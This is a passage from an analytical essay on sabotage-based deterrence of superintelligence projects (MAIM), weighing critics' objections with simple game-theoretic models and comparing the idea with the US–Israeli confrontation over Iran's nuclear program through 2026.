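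Abecassis considers the red line MAIM's main weakness. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he and his colleagues call an "intelligence recursion." Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which a threatener could react. Drawing the line just before that point is also hard, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add capabilities after the main training ends.

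Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that a recursion would take months or years addresses its speed, but not the difficulty of telling ordinary progress from forbidden progress. On that problem, they argue partly that red lines can be ambiguous and still work, since laws with vague words like "reasonable" influence behaviour. They add that states could clarify their red lines through continuing talks, and that early acts of sabotage could show the builder it had gone too far. The legal comparison is limited because courts can settle what "reasonable" means, and rival governments have no court to settle where a red line lies. Sabotage can also clarify a line only if the builder interprets the sabotage correctly while under attack.

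Abecassis also argues that the original proposal is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections instead of relying on espionage alone. But a threatener that cannot see whether the builder has crossed the line needs those inspections before its threat can work. To get them, Abecassis thinks, it would have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or even targets unrelated to AI, and he warns that states would resist such blackmail.

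The threatener can break the circle by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as the violation, because it can see a refusal. In the base example, attacking after a refusal is worthwhile only if more than 56% of the states that refuse are hiding a forbidden program. That is doubtful for AI, since companies and armed forces have many innocent reasons to keep inspectors out. Espionage could also start the process with a low p, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, and inspections could raise p later. The threat would then be weakest at the beginning, when the threatener needs it to persuade a rival to admit inspectors.

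Abecassis would move the red line back to chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to watch, but he admits that restricting them would also delay useful AI. He later helped write *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would limit the computation used in training, verify the limit by tracking chips, and ban dangerous research. Its drafters think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that new methods could weaken the agreement.

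### Losing a program and giving it up

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raised an objection to any threat based purely on sabotage. Halting a program would involve "essentially the same costs" as having a rival destroy it, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, so a builder may as well try to finish it.

In the formal models, a builder that tries and is sabotaged loses k, but when k is small, that loss deters the builder only if sabotage almost always works. The objection also becomes stronger once the builder has spent most of its money, because giving up will not recover it.

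However, an AI builder may have more to lose than its forbidden project. A physical attack would also destroy data centres that the builder could use to serve ordinary customers if it stopped the project. Suppose finishing the project would cost another 0.02 and bring the builder 0.36. If sabotage would destroy only the project, it has to work about 94% of the time to deter the builder. If a successful attack would also destroy equipment worth 0.1 in other uses, a 74% success rate is enough. Covert interference that spoils only a training run would not add this loss.

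A state that stops under MAIM may also get something in return. It keeps its own ability to sabotage its rival, so the rival cannot easily exploit the pause. Delaney thinks that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Being sabotaged while China raced ahead would be far worse for the United States than slowing down together. This answers part of Rehman and his colleagues' objection, though the builder still needs to believe that the threatener won't attack once the builder has stopped.

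### The danger of a hair trigger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also fear that MAIM would make both sides watch each other with near paranoia, because neither would know when the other's program had become dangerous. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in a passage that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats.

In response, Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race rather than MAIM, as they did when answering the worry about poor visibility. They also reject the RAND team's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive." In their view, the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and sabotage can be a proportionate form of self-defence.

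Whether they are right depends on how MAIM would change each side's expectations. The state in the earlier example has a critical belief of 29% and an imperfect warning system. If it initially puts the chance of a coming attack at 2%, an alarm raises that estimate to 27% and the state waits. If it starts at 4%, an alarm raises the estimate to 43% and the state strikes. A doctrine that made sabotage seem normal could be enough to move the starting estimate from 2% to 4%. Regular talks and verification could lower it, and nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger.

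Mazarr thinks the danger of a sudden shift is exaggerated in any case. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, and thinks it will take years to turn its advantages into new weapons and products. He writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts also expect a gradual competition. If so, neither government will see a moment when it must attack or be dominated.

But small steps can add up to a loss worth fighting to prevent, so a government that looks far enough ahead may still want to act early, as in the earlier example of a program that does its harm in two steps. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders could become frightened if they came to believe there was a single, decisive threshold.

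His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is for both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also learn as much as it could about the other's progress, keep up in AI, and make its own society and data centres harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience at the centre of their strategy. The main strength of this approach is that hardening reduces the advantage of striking first. But hardening also removes a way to stop a builder that is about to lose control of its system. And each country would try to see everything its rival was doing while concealing and dispersing parts of its own program, so one could succeed at watching only if the other failed at hiding.

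### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, again with the United States as the builder and China as the threatener.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

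Multiplying the probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney takes as the chance that descriptive MAIM will occur.

By Delaney's definitions, the first two premises already imply a delay of at least six months, so the chance of such a delay is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives in. Neither figure includes cases in which the threat works without China attacking. Delaney mentions that the United States might choose not to race visibly if it expected to give in, but the second premise leaves this possibility out. The estimate is therefore mostly about sabotage followed by American concessions, and the chance that the threat of sabotage deters could be higher or lower than 25%.

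China can react only if AI progress is slow enough to notice, but if it is too slow, the United States may never get a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a period of months or years could allow both the lead and the reaction. The main doubts about the second premise are that China would fear escalation and that attacking civilian data centres is far outside normal practice. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that intelligence and cyber agencies prepare to disrupt rivals even when little is at stake. Such preparations make an attack possible, but political leaders would still have to order it.

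The third premise concerns American politics. Delaney expects the public to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but thinks hawks could portray any concession as weakness. China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington might mistake a real threat for a bluff. Starting with small acts of sabotage could show that China was serious before either side had gone too far to negotiate.

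Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be desirable. That depends on the risk of nuclear war, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared between the United States and China compared with one dominated by the United States. Suppose a nuclear war counts as 0, a safe future dominated by the United States as 1 and a safe shared future as 0.8. If a slowdown raised the chance of safe AI from 50% to 70%, MAIM would be better than an unopposed American race as long as its risk of nuclear war was below 11%. If the race itself carried a 15% risk of nuclear war, as Hendrycks and Khoja's argument suggests it might, the limit would rise to 24%.

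People who disagree about these values will want opposite policies. Someone who prefers an American race should harden data centres, threaten severe retaliation and try to convince China that the United States will not crush it, while someone who prefers MAIM should keep them vulnerable and make China more aware of the danger. Delaney recommends research on verification and AI safety in both cases.

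### The claim that no equilibrium exists

Another objection, the "jackpot jinx," is that the prize for reaching superintelligence could be so large, perhaps infinite, that no threat of sabotage would produce a Nash equilibrium (the basic kind of equilibrium in the small game tree). In this argument, each state can develop AI moderately, race for the jackpot or attack its rival, and racing is always better than moderation.

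The claim about equilibrium is wrong. John Nash proved that every game with finite payoffs and a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, though it may require mixed strategies. An infinite jackpot takes the game outside that theorem, but an equilibrium still exists. If both states race and each has some chance of an infinite prize, neither can do better by switching to an option with a finite payoff, so both racing is an equilibrium, though a very dangerous one. The objection therefore implies that restraint will fail, not that there is no equilibrium.

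If the prize is finite, sufficiently reliable sabotage can deter the builder from racing. Suppose racing costs 2 and the threatener stops 90% of races. The builder refrains as long as the prize is worth no more than 20. For a prize of 100, the threatener has to stop 98%, and for a prize of 1,000, 99.8%. The objection is therefore an extreme case of the detection condition, and it is a good reason to doubt that imperfect sabotage could deter a government that believes superintelligence would give it permanent dominance.

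A huge prize for the builder may also mean a huge loss for its rival, which makes the rival's threat of sabotage more believable. But the builder still has a strong reason to go ahead, so the two are likely to clash unless the rival's sabotage is almost sure to succeed.

### What a delay would be worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence could slow AI development but probably couldn't stop it permanently. Algorithms and hardware would keep improving, and a state could eventually build systems more advanced than today's best without large data centres, so p and N would both fall. AI projects' defences might also improve until only missiles could stop the projects. A mistaken belief about activity in one data centre could then lead to nuclear war.

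Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there is always a danger that one of them does not. A long standoff might also encourage states to build AI systems that are good at defeating adversaries, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. They still think deterrence deserves further study, because a race would carry its own risk of nuclear war and leave less time for safety research. They do not claim to know which risk is greater.

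Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is temporary and want it to last for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify more reliably. Suppose such a system would arrive at a constant rate of 15% a year, and MAIM would break down at 5% a year, through war or a successful secret project. The better system would then come first three times out of four. If the breakdown rate rose to 15% as projects became easier to hide, the odds would be even. Delay is therefore valuable only if governments use it to prepare the better system, and their chances get worse the later they start.

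Abecassis reports some evidence that sabotage slows AI development but doesn't stop it. In exercises where participants played the United States and China, the two sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen even missile strikes stop AI development. As he says, the sample is limited, and the results of such exercises depend heavily on what the organisers assume sabotage can do.

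Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined builder. A threat aimed at the most dangerous methods could lead the builder to choose safer ones. Suppose a fast, fully automated route to superintelligence is worth 10 to the builder, a slower, supervised route is worth 6, and both cost 1. If rivals would sabotage the slow route only 10% of the time, it is worth 5.4 before costs. The builder then prefers the slow route if the chance of sabotage on the fast route is above 46%. If the builder had no alternative, deterring it from the fast route would require a 90% chance. Moderately reliable sabotage could therefore make the race safer by moving the builder to the slow route, even if it could not stop the builder altogether.

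This advantage depends on rivals being able to tell the two routes apart. The builder could claim to be on the slow route while secretly automating its research, and seeing what it is doing would again become the main difficulty, as the critic Arnold argued in AI Frontiers.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a builder that hardens its data centres and refuses talks, despite repeated warnings, reveals hostile intentions. But a state that merely fears attack would harden too, and RAND analysts recommend that the United States do so. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state is bidding for dominance, and that 90% of such states harden. If only 10% of other states harden, seeing a state do so raises that chance to 79%. If 60% of the others harden, the chance rises only to 39%. Hardening would be strong evidence only under an agreement to leave data centres vulnerable, because peaceful states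 would then have a reason not to harden.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates a world of sabotage threats as high-risk for war and medium-risk for loss of control of AI. It rates a coordinated halt low on both risks and an American national project high on both. These ratings are only two researchers' judgments, but they suggest that someone can consider MAIM dangerous and still prefer it to a race.

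### Sabotage as the guarantee behind an agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed using the ability to destroy data centres to support a treaty. *AI 2040: Plan A* centres on a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, both known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

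*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes how Plan A would make progress reversible. If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it. Each might hold a kill switch over the other's new data centres. Or each could build them in a third country, with the United States building in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. The data centres that train the most advanced models would also publish their methods, and companies in several countries could reach similar capabilities. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, presents Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction.

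Compared with MAIM, this plan would lower C and raise the chance that an attack works, because both sides would have agreed on the means in advance. Publication would raise p. The plan could also restore the ability to respond after the other side has struck, which MAIM lacks. Suppose each side would lose 3 if both sets of new data centres were destroyed. If each state's switch still works after its own data centres are gone, striking first gains nothing, because the rival will strike back and both will lose 3. A state that is struck first also loses no more than 3, so neither has a reason to strike out of fear.

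This stability would weaken if the first strike could disable the response. Suppose this happens 20% of the time, and the attacker then gains 2 while the victim loses 8. Striking a rival that would have waited brings an expected loss of 2. Waiting while the rival strikes brings an expected loss of 4, compared with 3 if both strike. The critical belief is 67%, meaning each side would strike only if it put the chance of the rival striking above that level. This is still much safer than the 29% in the earlier game. The two sides would need to be confident that nobody could disable a switch, trigger it by accident or persuade a host country to block it.

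The arrangement would also not restrict older data centres, copied models or new ideas. Publishing training methods might make a secret project cheaper, because a cheater could use what everyone else had learned. Plan A therefore needs good verification both inside and outside the declared data centres.

Semafor reported early criticism of the proposal from people who want AI to advance faster and who reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. According to a 2026 policy report by IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the government's existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on this research and prepare verification measures. Hendrycks chose the same activity as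 a red line, but IFP would begin with negotiation instead of a threat of sabotage.

### Where the dispute stands

| Condition | What MAIM assumes | Strongest objection | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is visible (p) | Large data centres and weak security let rivals follow progress | New algorithms and work inside companies are hard to see | Whether verification will improve before projects become easier to hide |
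| There is a usable threshold | States can recognise fully automated AI research in time to act | The line comes late, and builders approach it by degrees (Abecassis) | How long the last stage would take, and how much useful AI an earlier line would forbid |
| The threat is believable (the threatener's loss and C) | Governments will fear a rival's monopoly more than the results of sabotage | The builder can deter sabotage by threatening retaliation (Wildeford and Delaney) | Whether leaders will come to see superintelligence as a threat to their survival |
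| Sabotage works and lasts (N) | Projects depend on concentrated, fragile hardware | It slows progress without stopping it (*Against racing to AGI*) | Whether the delay would be long enough to reach an agreement |
| Stopping pays (G, k and assurance) | A shared slowdown is better than a race under threat of sabotage | A state that stops loses its program anyway (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr) | What the builder would get in return, and whether it would be safe from attack |
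| Striking first does not pay | Clear steps and regular talks will keep crises under control | Vulnerable projects and unclear evidence create a hair trigger (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*) | Whether MAIM would calm fears that already exist or add to them |

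## Iran: red lines, strikes and what followed

For more than twenty years, Israel and the United States threatened to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, by force if necessary. Iran has always denied wanting one. At first the two countries relied on sanctions and covert interference such as Stuxnet. In June 2025 they bombed Iran's nuclear sites openly, and on 28 February 2026 they went to war with Iran again. The case is unusually good for testing the conditions because, for much of that time, inspectors measured Iran's progress in kilograms of enriched uranium.

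Less than 1% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, and bombs typically use about 90%. The early stages take the most work, so enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

### The red line of 2012

In *PM Netanyahu Speech to the UN General Assembly in New York* (2012), Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called for a red line to stop Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. He argued for drawing the line at enrichment because it takes years and thousands of centrifuges in large plants, which Israel could see and hit. Iran could make a detonator in less than a year, he said, in a classroom-sized workshop that others might never find. He admitted that intelligence agencies had failed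 for over two years to notice Iran building an enrichment plant under a mountain. "Red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war," he said, and he predicted that Iran would back down if faced with one.

Netanyahu gave no figure in kilograms and did not say outright what Israel would do. Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, in *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*, took the line to be 240 to 250 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, and the threat to be an Israeli attack. Iran had produced 280 kilograms by February 2013, but it had assigned 113 kilograms for conversion into a solid oxide to fuel a research reactor in Tehran, which left 167 kilograms of gas. Over the next three months it produced another 44 kilograms and converted about two-thirds of that amount, so the gas stock grew by only 15 kilograms, to 182.

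Whether Iran had crossed the line depended on how easily it could turn the oxide back into gas. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported a former Israeli intelligence official's claim that this would take a few days, which implied that Iran was already over the line. Davenport and her co-authors estimated one to two weeks, with up to 60% of the material lost in the process. With a 60% loss, the 142 kilograms converted by May would have yielded about 57 kilograms of gas, for a total of 239 kilograms, just under the line. With no loss, the total would have been 324 kilograms. They also thought Iran would struggle to convert the oxide back without inspectors noticing. The line could therefore work only while inspectors had access.

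Iran appeared to take the threat seriously. According to NDTV (2013), its conversion of some 100 kilograms of uranium in 2012 averted a potential crisis and suggested to some observers that Iran was carefully staying below Israel's threshold. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear expert whom Ynet quoted in November 2013, thought Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack. But Iran had begun converting uranium before the speech. It also needed reactor fuel, wanted relief from sanctions, and may not have intended to build a bomb at that point. The threat probably affected how much uranium gas Iran kept, but Iran's restraint is weak evidence that it would otherwise have built a weapon.

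The threat did not stop the rest of the program either. Between February and May 2013, Iran increased its installed advanced centrifuges from 180 to 689 and added 886 of the older type. More centrifuges would shorten the time Iran needed to enrich its stock further, but installing them did not take the stock over the red line.

President Obama promised to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, a threshold that would have allowed Iran to go further than Netanyahu's would. A builder facing two threateners has to stay within the stricter one's limit if it believes that the stricter one can and will act alone. Many analysts doubted that Israel could destroy Iran's plant under the mountain at Fordow without American bombs.

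### The agreement of 2015

In November 2013 Iran and six major powers reached an interim deal. By July 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory*, Iran had diluted or converted to oxide all 209.1 kilograms of the 20% enriched uranium gas it had held that January. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock* calculated that Iran had enough oxide for one weapon if it turned the oxide back into gas and enriched it further, and recommended that a final agreement reduce the stock.

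The final agreement, in July 2015, capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for fifteen years. It also cut the number of working centrifuges and banned enrichment at Fordow. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor the enrichment plants and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also provisionally applied an additional protocol that gave them wider access. In return, the other powers lifted many of their sanctions.

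While the agreement lasted, most of the conditions for a peaceful outcome held. It set clear numerical limits, inspectors were likely to notice a violation, and a year was long enough for a threatener to respond. Iran also had something to lose by cheating, like a builder that a threatener pays steadily to hold back. The main weakness was that several limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, so a patient builder could wait them out.

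Netanyahu had expected a red line to give sanctions and diplomacy more time to work, and events followed roughly that course, although he opposed the resulting agreement because it left Iran with centrifuges. It is hard to say how much the threat of attack contributed to the agreement, because sanctions had already badly hurt Iran's economy and its government could have been responding to either pressure or both.

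### Withdrawal and the rise to 60%

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the agreed limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step. The assurance failed before the builder cheated, because the United States resumed the punishment while Iran was still complying.

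In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and ended the IAEA's access to its centrifuge workshops. In April, days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant that Iran blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60%. Sabotage may therefore have prompted Iran to move closer to a weapon, though the higher enrichment also gave it leverage in talks about reviving the agreement.

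Israel Hayom's *Iran's uranium enriched to 60% shrinks but problems persist* (2024) reported that Iran had diluted 31.8 kilograms of its 60% enriched uranium and that its stock had fallen to 121.5 kilograms. The IAEA gave no reason for the dilution. The stock then grew again by about 20 kilograms a month, and on 13 June 2025 it stood at 440.9 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). By the agency's rough estimate, about 42 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten.

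| Date | Most highly enriched stock | American estimate of the time to enrich enough for one bomb | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 182 kg at 20%, as gas | Two to three months | Declared nuclear sites |
| 2016 | Up to 300 kg at 3.67% | About a year | Declared sites, centrifuge workshops and wider access elsewhere |
| February 2024 | 121.5 kg at 60% | One to two weeks | Declared sites only |
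| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg at 60% | Probably less than a week | Declared sites only, until that day |
| November 2026 | Unknown | No reliable basis for one | None of the bombed sites |

These times cover enrichment only. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, thought Iran would need about a year to produce a bomb and another one or two years to fit it to a delivery vehicle. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. The Israeli government said it had evidence of recent work on weapon components. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had forbidden nuclear weapons in a religious ruling, and American agencies believed he had not reversed the 2003 decision to suspend Iran's weapons work.

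### Why the attack came in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States and Iran had been due to hold another round of talks on 15 June. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

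One explanation is that deterrence worked for years and then failed. In this account, Iran respected the 2012 line, later crossed it, and Israel carried out its threat. But by May 2022 Iran already had about 43 kilograms of 60% uranium, a more advanced stock than the one Netanyahu had wanted to prevent, and Israel waited another three years. Iran could reasonably have concluded that nobody would enforce the line. By May 2025 the American negotiator, Steve Witkoff, was demanding that Iran give up all enrichment. When a builder crossed a line long ago, complying with a threat attached to that line means undoing what it has done, which is a much harder demand than holding back. The deterrence account works better if the real threshold was an assembled weapon, because nobody has shown that Iran built one.

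The strikes can also be seen as an attack on an ambiguous program, as in Debs and Monteiro's account of Iraq. The ambiguity was narrower than in Iraq, since inspectors had verified nearly all of the 60% uranium, but nobody outside Iran could verify whether it was working on a bomb. Iran's stock had little civilian use, and Iran had failed for years to explain traces of undeclared nuclear material. This account explains why Israel and American intelligence could disagree about the same program, but not why the strikes began when they did. Starting to bomb on the day of an inspection is odd if doubt was the main problem. However, inspecting one new plant would not have settled what Iran intended, and Israel had prepared the attack long before.

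The timing fits best with a temporary weakness in Iran's position. In 2024 Israel had killed the leadership of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter an Israeli attack. Israeli strikes that October had damaged Iran's air defences, and in December the government of Syria, Iran's ally, fell. These events reduced the losses Israel could expect from an attack, and Iran was likely to repair some of the damage if Israel waited.

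The last two explanations complement each other. In the base example, a threatener that would lose 0.4 by attacking does not attack even if it is certain the program exists. If that loss falls to 0.1, a 28% suspicion is enough for it to attack. A smaller loss can therefore lead a government to attack without any new evidence about its rival's intentions. Iran's uranium stock gave Israel a reason to attack from about 2022, and the events of 2024 probably made the likely losses look acceptable.

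The retaliation was light enough to confirm that judgment. Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel, and Iran answered the American strikes with a single attack on a US base in Qatar, which it warned of in advance.

### How long a delay the bombing bought

The IAEA assessed that the attacks had affected seven sites that held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Trump immediately said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. Within days, the press reported a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set the program back by only a few months. The CIA's director said rebuilding the main facilities would take years, and in July the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years.

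The estimates differed partly because they measured different things. Replacing thousands of centrifuges and the plants that housed them would take years. But Iran might need only a small number of centrifuges to enrich some of its 60% uranium to weapons grade, and nobody could show that the bombs had destroyed that uranium. The day before the 2026 war, the IAEA reported that Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan. According to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*, the agency had not previously identified where such uranium was.

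American officials still disagreed about the damage in March 2026, after the second war had begun. In written testimony to senators, Gabbard repeated the word "obliterated" and said that Iran had made no effort since June to rebuild its enrichment capability (Time, 2026). In her spoken testimony, she said that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage and still intended to restore enrichment (Al-Monitor, 2026). She would not say whether Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat (Roll Call, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Trump had told members of Congress that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not attacked.

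Trump's claim is hard to reconcile with either version of Gabbard's testimony. A state that had not rebuilt its enrichment plants, or was only trying to, was not two weeks from a weapon unless it had a secret program that American intelligence had missed or did not mention. The attackers returned after eight months, much sooner than the Pentagon's estimate of the delay suggested they would need to. That does not prove that the first strikes delayed the program by only eight months, because the American government also gave other reasons for the second war, including a change of regime and Iran's killing of thousands of protesters.

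### What the inspectors lost

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June 2025 it had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections, but later that month the UN restored its sanctions. On 20 November the agency's board demanded information about Iran's uranium. That resolution prompted Iran to cancel the Cairo agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran did allow visits to sites that had not been bombed.

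In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable." Iran had an obvious interest in hiding its uranium, but even an innocent state in its position would have had a reason to refuse inspections. Inspectors who established which tunnels were intact and what they held would have given Israel and the United States a list of targets. This is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the states that wanted the inspections had just bombed the sites and might do so again. Jelnov and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that inspections harmed Iran relatively little compared with tough sanctions, but this was no longer true after June 2025.

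The loss of access has continued through the second war. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described "near-total, ongoing loss of monitoring" in June. The IAEA did inspect the Bushehr power plant that month, but it could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium, or say how many centrifuges Iran had. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that inspectors had still not returned to any site bombed in 2025. The agency also did not know the exact location of the plant it had planned to visit on the day the bombing began.

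Inspectors could account for 90% of the 440.9 kilograms and still be unable to rule out a weapon, because one bomb requires less than a tenth of that amount. If they found less than they expected, they would also have to decide whether the strikes had scattered the rest or Iran had hidden it.

Carrying out the threat therefore left the threatener with worse information on which to base later threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would have noticed a rush to build a bomb 90% of the time before the attack but only 60% afterwards. The base example requires 72%, so the attack would have to raise the builder's costs from 0.1 to at least 0.144 to make up for the loss. The bombing certainly made a large enrichment program more expensive, but it may have done much less to raise the cost of a small secret effort that used uranium Iran had already enriched.

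Monitoring had already been getting worse since 2021, so the strikes completed a loss that had started with the collapse of the 2015 agreement. Inspectors are also not the only source of information. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in commercial satellite images, and Israeli intelligence had shown in June 2025 how deeply it had penetrated Iran's military. The American and Israeli governments may still have a good chance of seeing Iran dig up its uranium, but nobody outside them can check that, and their public statements about the program have contradicted one another.

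### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It was the second time in nine months that Iran had been attacked between rounds of talks. The strikes killed Khamenei and several other leaders on the first day.

Nuclear sites were only a small part of the target list. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. In June, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the agency's account of the nuclear program had hardly changed since just before the war.

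The losses were far greater than those of 2025. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Arab states that hosted American forces, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest oil supply disruption on record. By November the US Department of Defense put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion. That month the president's party lost control of Congress, partly because of high prices and the war's unpopularity.

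How much an attacker suffers for an attack evidently depends on its aims. In June 2025 Iran's leaders could expect the bombing to end, so they had a reason to keep their retaliation small. A government has much less to gain from restraint when attackers have just killed its leader and talk of replacing the regime. The light retaliation of 2025 may also have led Washington to underestimate how damaging a larger war would be, though its internal estimates are not public.

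The two sides came close to a settlement. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) listed the remaining issues as limits on enrichment, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that, under a draft US officials read to journalists, Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Dilution is slow to undo, but a president can cancel a waiver in a day. Iran had good reason to notice the difference, because the United States had left the earlier nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, when Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait.

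By autumn the threat of more bombing had lost much of its force. Nakhoul and Irish (2026), in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, reported that Trump had come to believe renewed strikes would not change the outcome and could provoke Iranian attacks on energy facilities in the Gulf. In the terms of the formal models, another attack would delay the program too little to justify the consequences. He relied instead on a naval blockade, hoping that economic pain would force concessions on the nuclear program. This threat of punishment works only if Iran expects the pain to stop when it gives in.

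Neither side has given in. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Four days later, PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described a war with no end in sight.

### Does Iran now want a weapon more?

The attacks gave Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb. It had limited its program under an agreement that the United States abandoned, and it was attacked twice although it had not built a weapon. North Korea, which built nuclear weapons, has not been attacked. Khamenei had issued a ruling against nuclear weapons, but his son Mojtaba, who succeeded him after his death, may not feel bound by it.

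Iran has a motive to build a bomb, but there is no public evidence that it has decided to do so. Gabbard's spoken testimony described an intention to restore enrichment, which Iran has always claimed as a right, and not an intention to build a bomb. The vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels could have been moving uranium out or sealing it in. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that in November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the country would not send its enriched uranium abroad. A government would take that position if it were planning a bomb, but also if it regarded the uranium as its best bargaining chip.

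The attacks also gave Iran reasons to hold back. Israeli agents and aircraft had reached its scientists, commanders and supreme leader, so anyone running a secret program would have to expect that someone would report it. Bringing the uranium out of the tunnels might invite another strike. Iran probably wants a weapon more than it did before the attacks, but it may be less confident that it could finish one unnoticed. Iraq faced similar pressures after the Osirak raid and hid its program better.

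It therefore remains unclear whether the bombing reduced the chance of an Iranian weapon. Before June 2025 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb within about a week, but inspectors would have had a good chance of seeing it start. Iran now has fewer known working centrifuges, but there are no inspectors at the most important sites. The delay was a gain if Iran was about to build a weapon in 2025. If it was not, as the American assessment of March 2025 concluded, the bombing left the attackers unable to measure the program and gave the Iranian government more reason to finish it.

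### How far the case applies to AI

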